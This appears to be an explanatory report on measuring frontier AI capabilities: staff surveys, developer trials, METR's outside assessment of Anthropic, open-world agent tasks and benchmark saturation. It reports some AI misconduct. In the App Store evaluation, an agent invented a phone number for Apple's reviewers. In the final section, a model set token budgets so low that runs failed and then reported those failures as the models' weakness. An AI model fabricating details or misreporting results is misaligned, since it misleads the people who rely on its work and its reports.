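The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the most sceptical answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or become more doubtful on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

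METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up.

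The answer options were a more serious problem. Even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also doubted that staff could estimate the chance accurately, because they had to imagine how well the model would perform with better tools, possibly after spending little time with it. METR rated both this problem and the one with the answer options as significant.

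METR considered the small sample, the wording and the follow-ups minor problems. Anthropic told staff in the survey's opening line that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and it put the main question under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt pressure to be more reassuring in conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of those conversations. Surveying 160 people would not have fixed the main problems, because the respondents would have had the same answer options and the same difficulty in judging an unfamiliar model.

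METR also objected to the underlying argument, because showing that a model can't fully replace a researcher doesn't rule out the danger. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for dangerous research in other fields, without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

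METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from use becomes available only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

### Trials with software developers

A trial by METR (2025) gave reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an agent working alone. The agent's code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

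When METR repeated the trial with newer models, the data suggested that AI now sped developers up. But METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the true benefit was probably larger than the trial measured.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15. If the developer keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no benefit.

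Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes time per task misleading. Without AI, a developer might need an hour for each of three tasks, or three hours in total. With three agents working in parallel, each task might take 90 minutes, but all three would be done in that time. Time per task would rise by 50%, even though the total time would fall by half.

METR is changing the trial's design and exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Transcript analysis would not require anyone to work without AI, but researchers would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Laboratory trials with novices are less affected by the first problem because the researchers choose the tasks, but these trials take months.

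### Asking staff about speed and value

Surveys are much faster than trials, and a developer's own staff can use a model before anyone outside the company sees it, but the answers staff give depend heavily on what the survey asks. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful the results are to the person, their team or their managers).

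The speedup on a task can differ from the gain in value because people use AI to do work they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher uses AI to make a set of charts in half an hour, and making them by hand would have taken four hours, the task is eight times as fast. But if the researcher would never have made the charts without AI, they have not saved three and a half hours, and the gain in value may be small.

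An informal poll at Anthropic shows how much personal speed can differ from a company's progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that staff voted with emoji on Slack in October 2026. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. Its own estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

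Both figures could be roughly right. Suppose staff work takes up half the time needed to develop a better model, and waiting for training runs takes up the other half. If staff become 12 times as fast and the waiting time stays the same, the whole process takes about 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Outsiders with internal data

Outside evaluators can check a developer's account against internal records, including records on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive example so far. The work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training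 compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including much that METR could not publish. The main public measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

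| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how wrong the estimate could be. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the later acceleration looks larger than it is. However, scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated, so this method only partly avoids the saturation problem that made it necessary.

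METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If Anthropic's pace did double, then by this estimate it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

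Readers can't check much of this. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. METR was also due to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

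In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two, the level that mattered under its safety policy. With access to the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which the public could not have found. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

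Outside reviews vary greatly in depth and independence. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, and it kept the same right over an October review of a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report itself. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in either case. In the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. METR depends on developers for future access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise it.

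### A few long tasks in the real world

Evaluators without access to a company's records can give an agent a long task in the real world and study what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. The tasks would take a person days or weeks, and evaluators use few enough of them for experts to examine the transcripts in detail. People may help the agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA.

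In their first evaluation, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the program, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details.

The attempt cost about $1,000. Developing the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed both problems. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

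One success shows that a model can do a task under favourable conditions, but not how often it would succeed, and one failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators also can't reliably rank models from single attempts, because two attempts by the same model may differ more than attempts by different models.

More attempts would help, but they can be expensive. An experiment in which agents built a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) cost about $20,000 and took weeks of agent time. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved by itself. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record every intervention and publish the transcripts so that others can judge.

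To test a dangerous ability, evaluators can't let an agent attack a real company, and AISI's incident in July 2026 showed that even a supposedly contained test can reach outsiders. Evaluators have to choose harmless real-world tasks that require some of the same skills, such as managing accounts and dealing with unfamiliar organisations, so they are again relying on a proxy.

### Applying the safeguards anyway

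A developer can act without resolving the uncertainty. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $10 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth the cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1% ($10 million / $1 billion). The Opus 4.6 question could at most provide evidence that the chance is below 50%, which is far too weak to justify leaving the safeguards out.

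Biology was the first area in which developers acted as if a model had crossed a danger threshold without proof that it had. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and weapons-related misuse. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but could no longer clearly rule it out. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

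Anthropic reached a similar point on AI research in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a developer can meet the threshold in Anthropic's current policy in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The second condition addresses METR's earlier objection that research could speed up dangerously before AI fully automated it.

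On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

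Acting on a forecast avoids some of the delay of relying on lagging indicators such as benchmark scores. On 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Zinner also reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, so the announcement did not show that new safeguards were in place.

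Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. A related goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October 2026 for safeguards against biological weapons. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

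Precaution is harder to apply to AI research than to biology. A developer can limit biological misuse by blocking certain customer requests while still selling the model for other purposes. In AI research, the main user is the developer itself, and the most direct safeguard would be to stop or slow work it expects to benefit from. Monitoring that work may reveal a problem, but it doesn't slow the acceleration of AI research.

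In either field, once a developer treats a threshold as reached, safety depends on the safeguards, so somebody has to test those too. The developer must also still rule out the next threshold, and may again lack tests hard enough to do so. Precaution affects users as well, since filters strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes block legitimate researchers.

The table compares these options. The times for staff surveys and open-world evaluations are rough estimates.

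| Method | What it can show | How long it takes | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | How much a model changes people's performance on the chosen tasks | Months | The researchers, and participants not to withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
| Staff survey | What people with early access believe about a model | Days or weeks | The developer that writes the questions and the staff who answer them |
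| Outside assessment with internal data | Whether the developer's records support its claims, including claims about unreleased models | Eleven weeks for METR's November assessment | The evaluator's judgement, and the developer to share the relevant records |
| Open-world evaluation | That a model can complete a particular long task under favourable conditions | Days or weeks for each task, plus time to study the transcript | The evaluators to report all the help they gave, unless they publish the transcripts |
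| Safeguards applied as a precaution | Nothing about the model's ability, but they can reduce the harm if it is dangerous | As long as the safeguards take to build | The developer to apply the safeguards and test whether they work |

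## Whether harder tests have kept pace with models

A test can help to rule out a dangerous ability only while the best models still fail it. The table shows how long several tests lasted, from release until leading models first matched the experts' score or reached the test's ceiling. Models count as having reached the ceiling once they score at least 90%, or once people who build or review such tests judge that the test can no longer measure them.

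| Test | Released | Leading model's score around then | Expert score or ceiling reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | November 2023 | 35% (Claude 2) | within a year | 12 at most |
| WMDP (biology questions) | March 2024 | 82% (GPT-4) | June 2025 | 15 at most |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | August 2024 | 10% (early 2024) | late 2025 | about 15 |
| METR's 228 tasks (software and research) | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min (Opus 4.5) | May 2026 | just over 3 |
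| The Last Ones (practice network) | early 2026 | 16 of 32 steps (Opus 4.6) | not shown; 6 of 10 attacks completed | open |
| FrontierCyber (real systems) | June 2026 | 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | not yet; 38% | open |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | October 2026 | 65% (two models) | not yet; 82% | open |
| Zero Energy (practice network) | late 2026 | 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra) | on release | 0 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Ho and Berg reviewed WMDP in June 2025, but models may have reached its ceiling earlier. Progress on GPQA is better documented. Epoch AI lists Claude 2 (July 2023) at 35% and Grok 4 (July 2025) at 87%.

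Older tests stayed useful for longer. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, lasted about four years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and they can hardly score higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Models have reached the ceilings of newer tests sooner, though the time has probably shortened by less than the table suggests. If models have already reached the ceiling of a test from 2026, they must have done so within a year, while tests that will last longer still count as open. METR's enlarged set also started with little room, because when METR (2026) introduced it, Opus 4.5 was already only 1.6 doublings short of the 16 hours at which measurements became unreliable. Counting from METR's first set in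 March 2025 gives 14 months, about as long as Cybench lasted. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad question set from early 2025, has also held up better. Lee reports that its top score had risen from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026, which still left plenty of room after more than a year.

### The case that testers are falling behind

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models by mid-2027. The researcher argued that each new set of tasks costs more and takes longer to build than the last, so models may master it before it is finished. The prediction covers only fixed sets of tasks, not trials with people or outside reviews of a company's records.

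Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, similarly warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as quoted by Axios. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and help from human experts. Slater sells a competing kind of test, so he has a reason to call the existing ones inadequate, but the results from Irregular and AISI also suggest that they are.

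A single model can now score at or near the maximum on several tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (which tests how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments) and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI described these scores as the highest the tests could measure.

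METR's experience is perhaps the best evidence for this view. In February 2026 METR wrote that it had to build much longer tasks, but it did not publish results on them until November. For more than six months after its May notice about the 16-hour limit, it had no published task set that could reliably measure the strongest models. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown about 3.5-fold in that time. METR was also short of staff time. In May it listed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among the models it had published no horizon for, and explained that it could not test every release.

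Cotra had doubted in March that her colleagues could create new software tasks of a similar kind that would measure agents' true horizons. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Her doubt was partly justified. METR did produce a longer set, but it relied mostly on estimates of how long people would take and added tasks of a different kind.

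### Room left in newer designs

Testers can sometimes make a solved test useful again by raising its difficulty. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart describe SpireClimb, a test in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of games on the basic setting. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Because the game already had this setting, Epoch AI needed almost no extra work to get a test with plenty of room for models to improve.

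Other testers have turned to tasks that a program cannot grade, such as METR's tasks in designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed this move but said much more work was needed.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

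*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. They did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. On a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. A model may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to replacing an employee.

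In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

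These results show that a test can still be hard for the best models if it requires finished work and a person grades it. But the top score rose by 17 points in less than a month. If the two rounds are comparable, one new model closed almost half of the gap the October leaders had left. The rest may take longer, because the last requirements are probably the hardest.

The lack of passes also depends partly on which tasks Epoch AI kept. It had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Replacing solved tasks keeps a test informative about what models can't yet do, but a reader who sees only that models failed every task could miss that one had already passed a task that was dropped.

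### Measuring how much closer a model brings someone to harm

Musheno's analysis for CSIS implies that difficulty is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, an ability is dangerous if it weakens an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. It is more dangerous if it lets people complete that route who otherwise could not, or makes the harm faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. A model may explain uranium enrichment perfectly without supplying centrifuges, so a harder physics test would reveal little about the danger.

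Musheno proposes that testers start by naming the harm, who might cause it, and what resources they already have. The test should then show which obstacle the model removes, what that changes, and which physical limits and human steps remain. Testers should also ask whether the same ability helps defenders. Musheno wants the US government to coordinate tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without a model.

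In an experiment from August 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The result therefore suggests that well-equipped laboratories have a new ability, but it is poor evidence that a novice could do the same.

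The biology results support this view most clearly. Models outscored virologists on written tests, but in Active Site's laboratory trial they made no significant difference to whether novices finished the work. Slater made a similar complaint about hacking tests, telling Axios that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

But tests of this kind are usually the slowest, and much stronger models appeared soon after Active Site published its results. Testing four kinds of user would take even longer. Musheno's approach would improve the questions testers ask, but the results would often arrive too late for a release decision.

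In hacking, a test's difficulty is a much better guide to how far a model is from causing harm than it is in biology. Musheno accepts that an agent can carry out most or all of some attacks by itself. A practice network that is hard for models is therefore much closer to a real obstacle than a hard biology question is, provided the network has realistic defences.

### Setting a limit or ranking models

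People who disagree about whether tests have kept pace often want to use them for different purposes. The METR researcher's forecast is about whether tests can show that a model's ability is below some limit. A test that can't show this can still show which of two models is better.

Because most benchmarks saturate quickly, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines them statistically to place all the models on one scale. A very weak model and an extremely weak one may both score zero on a hard test, but an easier test can separate them. The tests can be linked because many models have taken more than one of them. At the top of the scale, the method still needs at least one test that the best models have not mastered.

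Rankings can be useful for safety. Mantell and Stewart report that on Epoch AI's hacking index, the best model that anyone could download in October scored 160, between OpenAI's leading models of March (157) and April (162). That puts downloadable models six to seven months behind OpenAI's. A government could use this lag to estimate how long it has before an ability seen in a restricted model becomes available to everyone, even if it can't tell exactly how dangerous the ability is. Some of the index scores rest on only a few tests, so the lag is approximate.

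However, a model ranking may not hold for other work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index but were 17 points apart on its own tasks.

Developers' safety policies mostly require evidence of an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test doesn't provide that just because models still fail much of it. GPT-6 Astra failed 62% of FrontierCyber's challenges, so the test can still measure better models. But in solving the other 38%, it found new flaws in real systems, which is concerning. Its failures don't establish a limit on its abilities either, because some of the remaining systems may have no flaw that any model could find.

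### What failure at judgment tasks rules out

GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard on any task, but it broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 completed attempts. A model can therefore be unreliable at designing research and still be very good at hacking. An agent attacking a network gets frequent, clear signs of whether a step has worked, while an agent planning research may not.

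Failure at judgment tasks is more relevant to AI research, where researchers must choose experiments and interpret results. A model that regularly does these badly probably can't replace a whole research team, so its failure is reasonable evidence against full automation if the tasks resemble the developer's own research and the model made a serious attempt.

Models' poor judgment is much weaker evidence against a large acceleration in AI progress, because people can supply the judgment while agents do the engineering. METR's and Epoch AI's tests still showed poor judgment in the best public models in the same month that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

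In biology, whether harder tests have kept pace with models depends on who is using the model. Someone following a published method may need correct instructions and practical help more than original ideas. A group trying to design something new would need much more judgment, so a model's failures of judgment would be more reassuring in that case.

Naam gives another reason not to treat a saturated test as proof of danger. He estimates that by September 2026, benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work. Even if the true ratio is much lower, models can saturate tidy tests well before they do ordinary work reliably. But the ratio comes from research and office work, and the gap may not be as large in hacking.

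### How much time money can buy

Money is not the main obstacle to building longer tests. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000, a small sum for a leading developer.

The harder problem is that timing people on a four-month task takes four months, however many people a tester hires. The table assumes that models now have a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, that this length doubles every 3.6 months, and that people work 160 hours a month. It also assumes that everyone starts today and succeeds on the first attempt.

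| Longest task | Months to time people on it | Months until models have an even chance | Months of use left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 working months | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 working year | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 working years | 24 | 24 | none |

Even with unlimited money, the tests would last at most a little over ten months, using tasks that take about five months to complete. The real figure would be lower. METR's last set became unreliable at 16 hours although it included tasks of nearly 30 hours, and a similar shortfall would remove another three months. Testers also have to recruit people, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do this work. If progress slowed to METR's original doubling time of seven months, the same tasks would last much longer.

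Testers can avoid waiting for people to complete long tasks by estimating how long the tasks would take them, as METR did for most of its November set, or by grading finished work against a professional standard, as Epoch AI does. Estimates make the time horizon less certain, and grading requires skilled staff to review each new model's work by hand.

Models could shorten the time it takes to build tests, but METR's staff have so far found them poor at designing tests. In Epoch AI's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models' abilities, which would have led a tester who trusted the result to underestimate them.

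Models can still help with smaller parts of building a test. A model wrote the research proposals for TASTE, and people supplied the judgments that turned them into a test. Even if testers worked faster, checking tests for faults would still be important. Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks by its October newsletter. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.
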